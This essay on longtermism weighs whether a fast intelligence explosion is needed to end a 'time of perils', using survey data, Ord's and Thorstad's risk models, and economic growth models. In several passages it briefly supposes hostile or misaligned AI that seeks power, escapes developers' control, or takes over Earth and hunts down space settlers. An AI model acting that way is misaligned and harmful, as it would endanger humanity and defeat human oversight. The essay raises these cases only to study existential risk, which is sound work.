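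Question format affects answers most when the probabilities are very small. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes an experiment in which the public's estimates of extinction risk differed about 750,000-fold depending on the format, and were much lower when people saw the odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers may be less easily swayed, but answers that might shift by nearly six orders of magnitude can't support an argument that requires risk to fall by four or five.

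The same post criticizes a LEAP question about how fast AI would progress by 2030. The institute asked what percentage of panelists would later say progress had been "rapid", and at first reported the average answer, 23 percent, as the probability of rapid progress. But someone who was certain that progress would be moderate would also answer 23 percent if they expected that share of the panel to misjudge it as rapid. The institute later corrected its wording.

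The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked over 4,000 researchers, in an open question, what worried them most about AI. It concludes that most were more worried about other things than existential risk. This is consistent with the 5 percent median, because a person can think extinction has a 5 percent chance and still worry more about misinformation, which seems nearly certain.

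Survey results also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who attended a Harvard event on the subject gave a median probability of around 50 percent for extinction or severe disempowerment, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers on a similar question. People who already worry about AI are more likely to attend such events or join forecasting groups. Selection can also favor skeptics. One person Field and colleagues interviewed said that academics who raise the idea of an intelligence explosion risk "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and others said that believers tend to leave universities for AI companies.

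### The record of long-range forecasts

Bales and colleagues warn that past predictions about AI suggest that its development is especially hard to foresee. One forecast in the 2023 survey has already failed. Researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics. Three years later, Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean community certified the proof. LEAP's experts did badly over a much shorter period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that they expected the best score on a difficult programming test to reach 33 percent by the end of 2030, but a model scored 33 percent on one set of its problems soon after the survey closed.

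Experts don't always underestimate AI. Between 2016 and 2023, researchers' predicted dates moved later for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues had asked about from the beginning. Forecasts for a single year have been fairly accurate. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project reports that forecasters' combined predictions for 2025 were about right on test scores but too low on AI companies' revenue. But Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI soon did about as well as people who expected it much later, so accuracy over one year doesn't tell us whose long-range forecasts to believe.

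Nobody has any record of forecasting what a superintelligence would prevent.

### Two questions a survey should ask

Forecasters can answer questions about hypothetical situations. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how much AI progress would accelerate if certain things happened first. A survey could use the same method to find out whether people think protection depends on speed:

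1. Suppose AI goes from matching the best human researchers to being superintelligent in less than two years, and humanity survives without permanently losing its potential. What is the probability that existential risk then stays below 1 in 100,000 per century, mainly because AI prevents disasters?
2. Suppose the same change takes at least thirty years and produces AI with the same abilities, and humanity again survives without permanently losing its potential. What is the probability that existential risk then stays below 1 in 100,000 per century, mainly because AI prevents disasters?

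Someone who answered 30 percent and 25 percent would think speed hardly matters, while someone who answered 30 percent and 1 percent would think protection nearly always requires a fast explosion. Researchers should compare each person's two answers, because the two medians could be equal even if half the respondents strongly favored one route and half the other.

The AI must have the same abilities in both questions. Otherwise, people may give a low answer because they take slow progress as a sign that AI can't become very intelligent. It would also help to tell half the respondents that progress was slow because research was difficult, and the other half that governments had held it back, since a rogue developer would be more dangerous in the second case. Asking whether risk falls below a fixed level means people don't have to estimate a tiny probability, though they would still have to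 imagine one.

Surveys on this question should include specialists in arms control or biosecurity as well as AI researchers. Whether a superintelligence developed gradually could protect the world depends largely on what governments would let it do, and those specialists probably know more about that. It would take centuries to find out who was right, so respondents' explanations might be more useful than their numbers.

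## How much speed matters to the value of reducing existential risk

It is possible to calculate how much longtermists would lose by waiting decades for a superintelligence, although forecasters haven't said whether one built that slowly could keep people safe. The calculation depends on how long the present danger lasts and how safe the world is afterward. A fast intelligence explosion could shorten the danger, but people dispute whether it would also make the world safer afterward, so it helps to vary the two numbers separately.

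### The Simple Model

Toby Ord introduced the basic model in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (2014) as a natural way to estimate that value, which the model puts at large but not overwhelming. Thorstad's *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) and its later version, *High risk, low reward*, extend the model and draw more critical conclusions from it.

What Thorstad calls the Simple Model has three assumptions. Every century of human existence has the same value, v. Humanity faces the same existential risk, r, in every century. And every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value comes after it. The chance of surviving the next i centuries is then (1 − r)^i, and the expected value of the future is

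V(world) = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20 percent per century, the whole future is worth four centuries. At 0.1 percent it is worth 999.

Now suppose that someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves every later century as it was. The chance of surviving this century goes up by fr. People who survive it get the value of this century plus everything that follows, which is v + v(1 − r)/r, or simply v/r. The action is therefore worth

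V(action) = fr × v/r = fv.

The value of cutting the risk by a given fraction does not depend on how large the risk is. Halving it is worth half a century whether it starts at 20 percent or 2 percent. At 20 percent there is ten times as much risk to remove, but survivors can expect a future only a tenth as long.

The value of reducing existential risk also has a low upper limit, because removing all of this century's risk would be worth just one century of human life. Thorstad considers an action that lowers the risk by a trillionth, which is worth a trillionth of a century of human life. Lifting several people out of poverty may well be worth more.

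The pessimist's position is worse if we compare equal reductions in percentage points, which a pessimist might call fairer because cutting a risk from 20 percent to 10 is much harder than cutting it from 2 percent to 1. Removing a tenth of a percentage point is worth half a century if the risk is 0.2 percent, but only a two-hundredth of a century if it is 20 percent.

Reducing existential risk is worth somewhat more if later centuries will be better than this one. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 50 centuries like the present one when the risk is 0.2 percent per century, but only half a century when it is 20 percent. If value grows with the square of that number, the figures are 49,950 centuries and 4.5. Without growth in value, even an action that cut the risk by a tenth in every century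 would be worth only five-ninths of a century at a risk of 20 percent. People who think the present risk is that high can therefore accept the astronomical value thesis only if they expect the risk to fall.

### The time of perils model

In Thorstad's version of the time of perils hypothesis, the high risk r lasts for N centuries and then drops to a much lower post-peril risk, which can be called q. A civilization that has reached safety has a future worth

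V_SAFE = v(1 − q)/q.

Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f is now worth

V(action) = fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + r(1 − r)^(N−1) f V_SAFE.

The first part is the extra value that people get during the perilous centuries, which is at most fv, as in the Simple Model. Nearly all the value is in the second part, r(1 − r)^(N−1) f V_SAFE, which Thorstad calls the crucial factor. The action raises the chance of surviving this century by fr. Humanity then has a (1 − r)^(N−1) chance of surviving the other N − 1 perilous centuries, and if it survives them, it gets V_SAFE.

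So an action has astronomical value only if the period of peril is short and the risk afterward is very low. To show why the peril must be short, Thorstad imagines a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying every day. If the danger lasts for a weekend and a long, happy life follows, it makes sense to spend a lot on surviving. If it lasts for a year, the chance of survival is about 4 in 10^36, and the person would do better to enjoy the time left.

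The table shows the value, in centuries, of reducing this century's risk by a tenth when r is 20 percent. Thorstad gives the figures in the first three rows for perils lasting 2, 10 and 20 centuries, and all other figures come from the same formula. The last row uses Carl Shulman's estimate of one in a million.

| Post-peril risk per century | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 10 | N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
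| 1% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 10.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 102 | 26.9 | 3.0 |
| 0.0001% | 20,000 | 16,000 | 10,240 | 2,684 | 288 |

The text of both papers mistakenly gives 160 centuries as the value for a two-century peril and a post-peril risk of 0.1 percent. Thorstad's own table shows that the value is 16 centuries at that risk, and 160 at a risk of 0.01 percent. Anyone who relied on the text would overestimate by a factor of ten how much post-peril risk longtermists can accept.

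### Speed compared with depth of safety

If an intelligence explosion ends the period of high existential risk within this century and leaves a risk of 0.01 percent per century, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth 200 centuries.

If AI improves by only 2 percent a year and has to become a thousand times as capable before it can make the world equally safe, that will take about 350 years. The model uses whole centuries, so N is 4. The value falls by about half, to 102, because humanity has to survive three more centuries at 20 percent risk per century, and the chance of doing so is 0.8³, or 51 percent.

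Finally, suppose that the explosion happens on schedule but the AI protects less well, leaving a post-peril risk of 1 percent instead of 0.01 percent. The value of reducing risk then falls by a factor of a hundred, from 200 centuries to 2, whereas slowness only halves it. Reducing risk would therefore be worth about fifty times as much with a slow AI that made the world very safe as with a fast one that made it only fairly safe.

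One could object that these factors depend on the examples chosen. A wait of 2,000 years would reduce the value by much more than a factor of two, and nobody has shown that a hundredfold difference in safety is the right comparison for a wait of three centuries. A fairer test is how long a delay would cancel out a given improvement in safety. If the risk during the perilous period is 20 percent per century, a tenfold reduction in post-peril risk offsets about ten more centuries of peril.

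Opinions about post-peril risk also differ far more than opinions about timing. Shulman's estimate was at least ten thousand times lower than that of the commenter he was answering. People who expect superintelligence mostly disagree about whether it will take years, decades or a few centuries.

The result depends on how high the risk is during the delay. Three extra centuries leave 58 percent of the value at Ord's estimate of one in six per century, but only an eighth if the risk is 50 percent per century. Someone who thinks the risk is that high has a strong reason to want the dangerous period to end soon, though even an eightfold loss is much smaller than a hundredfold one.

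The loss is even smaller for a takeoff lasting decades. If the 20 percent risk is spread evenly over the century, waiting fifty years for protection reduces the chance of reaching safety by only about a tenth.

Losing half the value should still matter to a longtermist. In the 350-year example, humanity's chance of ever reaching safety falls from 80 percent to 41 percent, and an enormous number of future people might never exist. Other things being equal, longtermists should much prefer the shorter peril. That gives them a reason to want AI to make the world safe soon, but not a reason to abandon the astronomical value thesis if AI turns out to be slow, because anyone who considers 200 centuries astronomical will presumably say the same of 102.

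A critic who thinks protection requires a fast explosion can accept all this arithmetic and still argue that slow AI would not produce the same safety later, since it would leave a world of rivals whom nobody could control. If so, the right comparison is between 200 centuries for a fast route with a post-peril risk of 0.01 percent and 1.1 centuries for a slow route with a post-peril risk of 1 percent. Nearly all of that gap comes from the difference in post-peril risk. The model therefore can't refute the critic, but it shows that delay alone is a weak objection to slow development. The critic needs to argue that slow development would make the eventual protection much worse.

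### How haste can backfire

So far we have assumed that the perilous risk is the same on both routes. But a hurried transition may be more dangerous than a careful one, because developers have less time to find out what goals their AI systems have.

Suppose that a fast transition takes one century and carries a 50 percent risk of existential catastrophe, while a slower one takes four centuries with a 10 percent risk in each. Humanity has a 50 percent chance of reaching safety on the fast route and a 66 percent chance (0.9⁴) on the slow one. If the risk falls to 0.01 percent per century after the transition, the future is worth about 5,000 centuries on the fast route and 6,560 on the slow one.

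The slow route is better only if its risk is below about 16 percent per century, because four centuries at that rate carry about the same total risk as one century at 50 percent. Slowing down therefore helps only if it makes each century much safer, and careful AI development would do nothing by itself to prevent other dangers in those centuries, such as nuclear war.

In this example, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth 500 centuries on the fast route and 73 on the slow one, even though the slow route leads to the better future. This is because a tenth of a 50 percent risk is five percentage points, while a tenth of a 10 percent risk is one. So longtermists have to choose between routes by comparing the chances of reaching safety, not by asking which route makes their work more valuable.

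It also means that Thorstad's conclusion about pessimism has an exception. If the peril lasts only one century, reducing its risk by a fraction f is worth frv/q, which rises with r. Pessimism about this century then strengthens the case for reducing risk, as most people would expect. Thorstad's models count against pessimists mainly when the danger lasts for many centuries.

A delay much shorter than a century might also matter. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan works out how a 12-month pause at the start of an 18-month takeoff could cut risk from 75 percent to 40 percent, the drop that the AI Futures Project estimated. Gan measures danger as a hazard, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens if it hasn't happened already. If the hazards over a period add up to H, the chance of catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−H).

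At full speed, H is 1.386, which gives the 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A pause at the start adds 0.018 to H, because even the first model is slightly dangerous. But safety research during the pause cuts all later hazard to 36 percent of what it would have been, so H falls to 0.511 and the chance of catastrophe falls to 40 percent.

The pause adds little danger because it comes early. In Gan's scenario, three-quarters of the danger at full speed falls in the last three months, when the AI is most capable. Gan also considers a policy in which a company puts all its computing power into safety research for a year, then develops the AI on the original schedule while using all its spare computing power for safety. This lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8 percent, even if safety research is about 30 percent less productive than Gan's main scenario assumes.

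On these figures, the pause multiplies the chance of surviving the takeoff by 2.4, while a year of exposure to other risks, at 20 percent per century, reduces the expected value of the future by only about 0.2 percent. So the benefit of a short delay at the right time could outweigh the harm from three extra centuries of waiting.

But Gan chose a value for the productivity of safety research that reproduces the 40 percent estimate, so the scenario isn't independent evidence that a pause would work. If the research achieved nothing, the same pause would slightly raise the chance of catastrophe, to about 76 percent.

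### Whether faster progress lowers the total risk

Some economists argue that speeding up technology as a whole is usually safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, distinguish two kinds of risk from technology. State risk lasts for as long as people have a technology, as with nuclear weapons. Transition risk comes from developing the technology, like the chance that a new kind of experiment goes wrong.

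If all risk is state risk, faster progress through a dangerous stage lowers the total risk because people spend less time in that stage. Suppose that people have learned to make deadly pathogens but not yet to stop them, and that this stage carries a risk of 0.2 percent a year. If the stage lasts fifty years, the total risk is about 10 percent. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts twenty-five years and the total risk is about 5 percent.

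Doing dangerous experiments sooner doesn't change the total transition risk if each experiment has the same chance of ending the world whenever it happens. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cover all these cases by letting the hazard depend on the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. Doubling the speed then multiplies the risk incurred during a given stage by 2^(ζ−1). The risk is halved if ζ is 0, unchanged if it is 1, and doubled if it is 2.

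Much of the disagreement about a fast intelligence explosion could be expressed as one about ζ. People who fear that somebody will make a terrible weapon before defenses are ready are mostly worried about state risk, and have a reason to hurry toward the defenses. People who fear that developers will lose control of a rapidly improving AI think ζ is above 1 for AI, since doing two steps at once leaves less time to learn from the first. Gan assumes that state hazard and the hazard of each new step are equally large at full speed. In that scenario, speed does harm only by leaving less time for safety research.

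The distinction also affects what happens if people stop developing new technology. If they stop at a level of technology with a constant state risk, however small, catastrophe becomes certain in the long run. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to 1924. It might be safer for a while, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if they kept repeating the century, one would presumably end in disaster. If all the risk comes from new developments, however, stopping is the safest choice.

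How safe a permanent limit on AI would be therefore depends heavily on whether other technologies continue to pose a state risk. The limit would prevent the dangers of developing more capable AI, but people would have to remove any remaining state risk without superintelligence.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a reason to expect the peril to end without an intelligence explosion. As people get richer, further consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they become willing to give up more consumption for safety. The risk first rises with technology and then falls as people spend more on preventing it, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

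In the main simulation, technology improves at an ordinary rate of 2 percent a year, and the risk of catastrophe is about 0.1 percent a year today. The risk starts to fall about 25 years from now, and humanity has a 65 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe forever. Jumping ahead today by ten years of technological progress would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

In the simulation, the risk eventually falls by only about 0.4 percent a year, so it would take roughly 1,800 years from its peak to reach 0.01 percent per century. Humanity still has a fairly good chance of surviving because the total risk is finite, even over an infinite future. A long future is therefore possible without the sudden drop to a low level of risk in the time of perils model.

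Thorstad criticized an earlier version of this argument for treating consumption as the main source of existential risk, when pessimists mostly worry about technologies such as AI and engineered pathogens. In the newer model, technology raises the risk directly. But Thorstad also doubted that governments would spend the right amount on safety, and that objection still applies. Each country would rather let others pay, and most of the benefit goes to people who can't vote yet. Safety technology can also be dangerous. Ord, for example, opposes research on deflecting asteroids because somebody might use it to aim one at Earth.

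Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse their result. In their example, safety measures improve at a rate that technology can't affect, dividing the risk by (1 + t)² after t years. If the danger from technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total risk is finite and humanity has about a 14 percent chance of lasting forever. If the danger instead grows as (1 + t)^1.5, catastrophe is certain.

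People fear that in an intelligence explosion, AI would speed up dangerous technology, while treaties, inspections and public trust would take about as long as they do now. If AI sped up the safety measures equally, the danger would pass sooner.

### What the time of perils model leaves out

The model's unit is a century, so it treats a takeoff lasting a week the same as one lasting ninety years. A model with one-year steps avoids this problem. Muñoz Morán (2023) built one for Rethink Priorities in *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?* and used it to compare 20 combinations of risk and growth in value.

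One of the options is for risk to return, as it might if a civilization survived the dangers of AI and later met hostile aliens. Muñoz Morán found that adding a second perilous period lowered the value of reducing risk by only about 25 percent on the standard settings. Assumptions about growth made far more difference than this, and more than even the hundredfold effect of post-peril risk. With a single time of perils, reducing risk was worth 11 million times as much if the value of a year grew with the cube of time as if it stayed constant.

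Muñoz Morán's standard post-peril risk is 0.01 percent per year, or about 1 percent per century. One commenter objected that at this rate, a civilization would have only about a 1 in 10^43 chance of surviving another million years. Misreading the rate as 0.01 percent per century would understate the risk by a factor of a hundred and put that chance at 37 percent.

The assumption that risk stays constant is a simplification. Risk might keep falling as defenses improved, or rise if a treaty weakened. Thorstad's formula also treats the risks as known, but someone who gives even a modest probability to a very safe future will get a much larger value for reducing existential risk.

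The model also assumes that an action affects risk only in the present century. Muñoz Morán doubts that the effects of most actions last longer than about 50 years. A commenter suggested benign AI as an exception, since it might protect people for a very long time. If so, work that made such an AI more likely would be worth more than the table shows, whether the AI arrived quickly or slowly.

The model treats every catastrophe as extinction, so it also leaves out futures that are worse than extinction. For example, a singleton with cruel goals might keep people alive and miserable for a billion years. If such futures are more likely after a fast takeoff, including them would make a hurried route look worse, though a slow takeoff could also end in permanent tyranny.

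People alive today have a reason to care about speed that the model omits. A fifty-year delay might reduce the value of humanity's long-term future only a little, but most of today's adults would die before it ended. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) considers only the interests of existing people and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. On that view, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting, and the best strategy under many assumptions is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. Bostrom had also planned to work out the best timing for minimizing existential risk, but left that out because the paper was already long.

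The model leaves out any link between speed and post-peril risk, which is its most important omission for the question of whether protection requires a fast explosion. It lets one choose N and q separately, but the way AI develops will probably affect both. A sudden singleton might suppress dangers better than rivals could, or slow development might lead to better safeguards.

Even a weak link between speed and post-peril risk would matter. In the 350-year example, the slow route was worth 102 centuries and the fast one 200, with a post-peril risk of 0.01 percent on both. If the extra time let people halve that risk to 0.005 percent, the slow route would be worth 205 centuries, slightly more than the fast one despite three more centuries of danger. If rivalry doubled the risk to 0.02 percent, the slow route would be worth only 51 centuries.

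## Longtermist arguments that do not need an intelligence explosion

The time of perils model requires risk to fall low enough soon enough, but AI doesn't have to be the cause. Some longtermist arguments don't need risk to fall at all. People who think a fast intelligence explosion is unlikely can therefore still make several longtermist arguments, though some are much better than others.

### Wisdom

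Carl Sagan thought people were in danger because their power had grown faster than their wisdom. *High risk, low reward* discusses two attempts to explain how wisdom might catch up. Bostrom suggests, on an optimist's behalf, that humanity's "sanity level" could rise this century as prejudices recede and people get used to thinking about global risks. Ord compares humanity to a child who will grow up. He thinks civilization as a whole could acquire virtues such as patience and unity even if individuals became no more patient.

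Thorstad replies that neither writer explains how wisdom would reduce risk by several orders of magnitude. He takes unity as an example. A country with 5 percent of the world's people that considers only its own interests counts a twentieth of the harm of extinction, so uniting the world would make preventing extinction at most twenty times as important to whoever was in charge. If a risk of 20 percent per century fell in proportion, it would still be 1 percent per century.

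This calculation probably underestimates the value of unity, because it covers only how much governments care about existential risk. Uniting rival governments would also end their fear of a first strike, even if people cared little about future generations. But unity that complete would amount to a singleton formed by treaty, which is much harder to achieve than better trade and climate agreements.

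Thorstad is also doubtful about patience. Some governments have appointed commissioners to look after future generations, but voters would probably reject a government far more patient than they are. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) gives an economic reason to expect impatience. In its model, people care about their descendants, but a higher risk of extinction makes them discount the future more, and having more children doesn't offset this. People therefore have less incentive to prevent extinction when the risk is higher. Each fall in risk should likewise make people more willing to pay for the next one, but something else would have to start the process.

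### Wealth

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 model, in which richer societies buy more safety, developed from one that Aschenbrenner published in 2020. In the earlier model, some people work on consumer goods and others on safety, and better technology makes both groups more productive. If C is the output of consumer goods and H the output of safety, then

existential risk = δC^ε H^(−β),

where δ is a constant, ε measures how strongly consumption raises risk, and β measures how strongly safety work lowers it. Suppose consumption grows fourfold and safety output sixteenfold. If ε and β are both 1, risk falls to a quarter of its old level. If ε is 2, it doesn't fall at all.

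Aschenbrenner proves that, under a range of conditions, the best policy moves workers into safety work quickly enough to drive risk toward zero, even without AI. The value people place on extra consumption must fall fast enough as they get richer, and consumption must not raise risk much faster than safety work lowers it. Risk may rise for several centuries before it falls.

*High risk, low reward* calls this one of the best arguments for the time of perils hypothesis. Thorstad objects that technology is a bigger danger than consumption. Simply replacing consumption with technology in the equation doesn't meet this objection, because technology is an input to both kinds of work, while Aschenbrenner's proofs concern outputs. The 2024 model is therefore an improvement, since it treats technology directly.

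The assumption of good policy is harder to defend. Aschenbrenner allows for planners who care somewhat less about the future than the present, but not for short election cycles. Wealth would also have to outweigh the impatience described in *The Paradox of Doom*. The argument is still useful to longtermists who doubt that AI will improve quickly, because it requires only ordinary economic growth and fairly sensible governments.

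### Space settlement

A disaster on one planet wouldn't end a civilization that lived on many. The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that settling space is the only real prospect for humanity's long-term survival, and Elon Musk gives a similar reason for wanting to settle Mars.

Thorstad objects that space settlements would protect people mainly against dangers that make up little of the total risk. Ord puts the chance of a natural existential catastrophe in the next century at 1 in 10,000, and the chance of one from climate change at 1 in 1,000. Eliminating both would lower his estimate of the total risk only from 16.7 percent to about 16.6 percent. Most of the rest comes from AI and engineered pathogens. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a superintelligent machine could take over the Earth but be stopped by a few colonists on Mars.

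*Space settlement and the time of perils* (Rendall 2024) answers that some settlements would deliberately cut themselves off. A hostile AI or a dangerous idea can travel as a signal, but someone has to receive it. People who left Earth for religious reasons, or to protect humanity from extinction, might refuse all contact. Humanity could have a long future even if only a minority of settlements survived.

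How much this helps depends on which dangers the settlements share. If ten settlements each had an independent 20 percent chance of destruction in a given century, the chance of losing all ten would be about 1 in 10 million. But if there were also a 1 percent chance of a disaster that would destroy all ten, that chance would be at least 1 percent.

In the comments on Rendall's post, titotal argues that a hostile AI is that kind of danger. An AI able to kill everyone on Earth could presumably send probes after people living elsewhere, and a present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years. JordanStone thinks that settling the galaxy might even increase the risk, because each new colony might invent something that destroys all the others. If each colony had a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of doing so, a thousand colonies would face a risk of almost 10 percent per century. Arepo thinks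 some of these fears are exaggerated and cites an estimate that lasers are effective against a target that can react only within about one light-second, which is less than the distance to the Moon.

Settlements many light-years apart would be safer, since they would have years to prepare for an approaching threat. Thorstad thinks people will need many millennia to spread that far. Even if they needed only 2,000 years, a risk of 20 percent per century would leave them about a 1 percent chance of surviving that long. Space settlement is therefore a poor way to end a very dangerous period, but it might help to keep risk low once something else had reduced it.

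### Uncertainty about the level of risk

One argument relies on uncertainty about future risk, so it does not need to show how risk will fall. Shulman (2022), in *Comment on 'The discount rate is not zero'*, applies a result from the economist Martin Weitzman, who showed that when people are unsure which discount rate is right, the lowest plausible rate determines how much the distant future counts. Existential risk acts like a discount rate because it reduces the chance that anyone will be alive to enjoy a future benefit.

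Suppose someone thinks existential risk is equally likely to be 20 percent in every century or 0.01 percent in every century. On Ord's Simple Model, humanity can expect 4 more centuries at the higher rate and 9,999 at the lower, so the average is about 5,000. Averaging the two rates first gives a risk of about 10 percent per century and only 9 more expected centuries. The larger figure is correct because only one of the two rates is true, and nearly all of the expected future comes from the possibility that it is the lower one.

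If humanity survived, the same person's estimate of the risk would fall from 10 percent per century to about 2 percent after ten centuries and about 0.2 percent after twenty. Neither possible rate would have changed, but surviving that long would be strong evidence that the low rate was the true one.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, Rendall's follow-up post, applies similar reasoning to published estimates. The Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, used an extinction risk of 0.1 percent per year. At that rate, humanity has less than 1 chance in 22,000 of surviving for 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the rate is at least ten times too high. Giving equal odds to annual risks of 0.1 percent and 0.01 percent raises the chance of survival to about 18 percent.

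However, a long expected future doesn't make reducing risk today astronomically valuable. On the Simple Model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century at either rate, so it is worth the same to someone who doesn't know which rate is right. That person can't multiply the high risk from one case by the long future from the other.

Shulman avoids this mistake because his uncertainty is about later risk. Suppose that the risk is 20 percent this century and is equally likely to drop to 0.01 percent per century afterward or stay at 20 percent. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18 percent, then adds about 100 centuries to humanity's expected future, half as much as if the drop were certain. Shulman thinks humanity has a better than even chance of reaching a safe state. Aligned AI is one of his reasons, but the calculation is the same if the safety comes from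 air filters or a treaty.

Shulman adds that his opponents need to be more than 99 percent sure that no safe state is coming. In the same example, someone exactly 99 percent sure would value the reduction at about 2 centuries, or about 200 centuries if the safe state had a risk of only one in a million per century.

### Whether a small chance of safety is enough

Chappell (2025) generalizes this point in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*. If a 1 percent chance of an enormously valuable future is enough to make the expected stakes high, the other 99 percent hardly matters unless it contains an equally large chance of something terrible. One version of Thorstad's paper argues that the time of perils hypothesis is "probably false", and another argues that the case for it is inconclusive. Chappell replies that a hypothesis can be probably false and still determine what people ought to do.

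This is correct as a point about expected value. In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, Thorstad (2025) responds that longtermists have to argue for the 1 percent instead of just assigning it. He compares their reasoning to Pascal's wager, which says that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it wise to believe in God. Critics reply that a god who punishes believers might be just as likely. Thorstad invents a "time of carols" in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would give this a probability below 10^(−100), and he thinks most detailed claims about the distant future also deserve very low probabilities because so many of them are incompatible with one another.

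The version of the time of perils hypothesis that gives the highest values specifies how high risk is now, how soon and how far it will fall, and how long it will stay low. Thorstad says it isn't obvious that these claims together have a probability near 1 percent, or even near 1 in 100,000.

A commenter who appears to be Chappell calls the carols far less credible than the time of perils, and says the original post was explaining how expected value works, not trying to persuade people who consider the probability negligible. Another commenter suspects that the real disagreement is over how large the probability is, and would disagree with Thorstad if he meant something below 1 in 10,000. *Extinction risk and longtermism* proposes a 5 or 10 percent chance that something will ensure humanity's long-term survival. When a commenter asked why it wasn't 0.5 or 50 percent, the answer was that this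 was just a subjective judgment.

The reasonable number depends on the form of the hypothesis. It is much easier to believe that risk will fall than that it will never rise again. Suppose risk falls to one in a million per century but returns to 20 percent for one century in every hundred, perhaps because of a new weapon. Humanity could then expect to last about 500 more centuries, instead of the million it could expect if risk stayed low.

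Wisdom, wealth and treaties between ordinary governments might all reduce risk, but none of them easily explains why risk would stay low. AI that can preserve an institution's goals for millions of years would explain this better. Longtermists whose arguments need risk to stay low permanently may well have to rely on such AI, but it could preserve those goals even if it took two hundred years to build instead of two.

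Thorstad also warns against repeatedly using small probabilities, a strategy he calls "shedding zeroes". Chappell reports figures from *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney 2023), in which some longtermists think their best projects are at most 10 times as valuable as the best work on present problems, while others say 10,000 times or more. If a longtermist started with a ratio of 10,000 and then admitted that it held only if two independent claims were true, each with a probability of 1 percent, the ratio would fall to 1. A ratio of 10 would fall to 0.1 with just one such claim.

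Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice*, by David Bernard, breaks the popular longtermist argument about AI into 18 premises it might need. Six concern whether risk is high now, including the premise that companies will deploy some misaligned AI that seeks power. Five concern whether risk will later fall, including the premises that aligned AI will stay aligned and that there are no unknown dangers it can't handle. Another five concern whether the future will be good, including for animals and digital minds, and two concern ethics. If the premises were independent and each had a 75 percent chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 0.56 percent. At 50 percent each, it would be 0.00038 percent.

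Bernard offers these figures only as an illustration, since some premises may be unnecessary and many are related. For example, an AI able to prevent pandemics would probably also be good at stopping hostile AI. He still thinks a low probability for the whole argument is reasonable, and says that anyone who relies on it alone must be comfortable acting on probabilities below 1 percent.

None of Bernard's 18 premises requires a fast intelligence explosion. He mentions an explosion only in a stronger version of the first premise, and says the dangerous systems need not be superintelligent. Speed matters most to his sixth premise, that other dangers won't kill everyone before aligned AI is ready. Longtermists who drop the fast explosion also have one less claim to defend. "AI will make the world safe" is at least as probable as "AI will make the world safe after a fast explosion", because the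 second claim includes the first.

Some people would refuse to act on a probability this small however much was at stake, and philosophers call the opposite view fanaticism. Thorstad lists several proposed thresholds for ignoring small probabilities: around 1 in 100,000 from the Marquis de Condorcet, 1 in a million from the mathematician Émile Borel, and 5 in 10^16 from the philosopher Bradley Monton. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill have suggested that a billion dollars of well-aimed spending would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. If there is only a 1 percent chance that a long, safe future would follow, the combined probability is 1 in 10 million, which is below Condorcet's and Borel's thresholds but above Monton's.

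Risk might also fall gradually. Commenting on Chappell's post, tobycrisford first objected that anyone who expects a vast future has to believe in absurdly small risks in later centuries, then withdrew the objection after working out that risk could decline much more slowly. If the risk is 1 in 5 this century, 1 in 6 in the next, 1 in 7 in the one after, and so on, the chance of surviving n centuries is 4/(n + 4), and the expected length of the future is infinite.

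The total grows so slowly, however, that it adds up to only about 58 centuries over the next billion years. If the value of a century also rises in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, the total is about 40 million times the value of the present century. A gradual decline in risk can therefore support the astronomical value thesis, but only if life keeps getting better or the population keeps growing.

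### Improving the future instead of lengthening it

Longtermists can also try to make the future better, not just longer. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from Forethought, argues against Bostrom's rule of thumb that altruists should maximize the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. If P is the chance of avoiding one and K is the expected value of the future if people do avoid it, then the value of an action x compared with a baseline b, in which one does nothing useful, is

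(P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b).

The first term is the benefit of making survival more likely, and the second is the benefit of making the future better if humanity survives.

The paper gives an example in which Bostrom's rule favors a policy that does more harm than good. A strong world government would reduce the risk that bioterrorism causes extinction from 1 percent to zero, but its authoritarian rule would make every later period 5 percent less valuable. If the future without this government is worth 1, the lower extinction risk adds 0.01 and the authoritarian rule subtracts 0.05.

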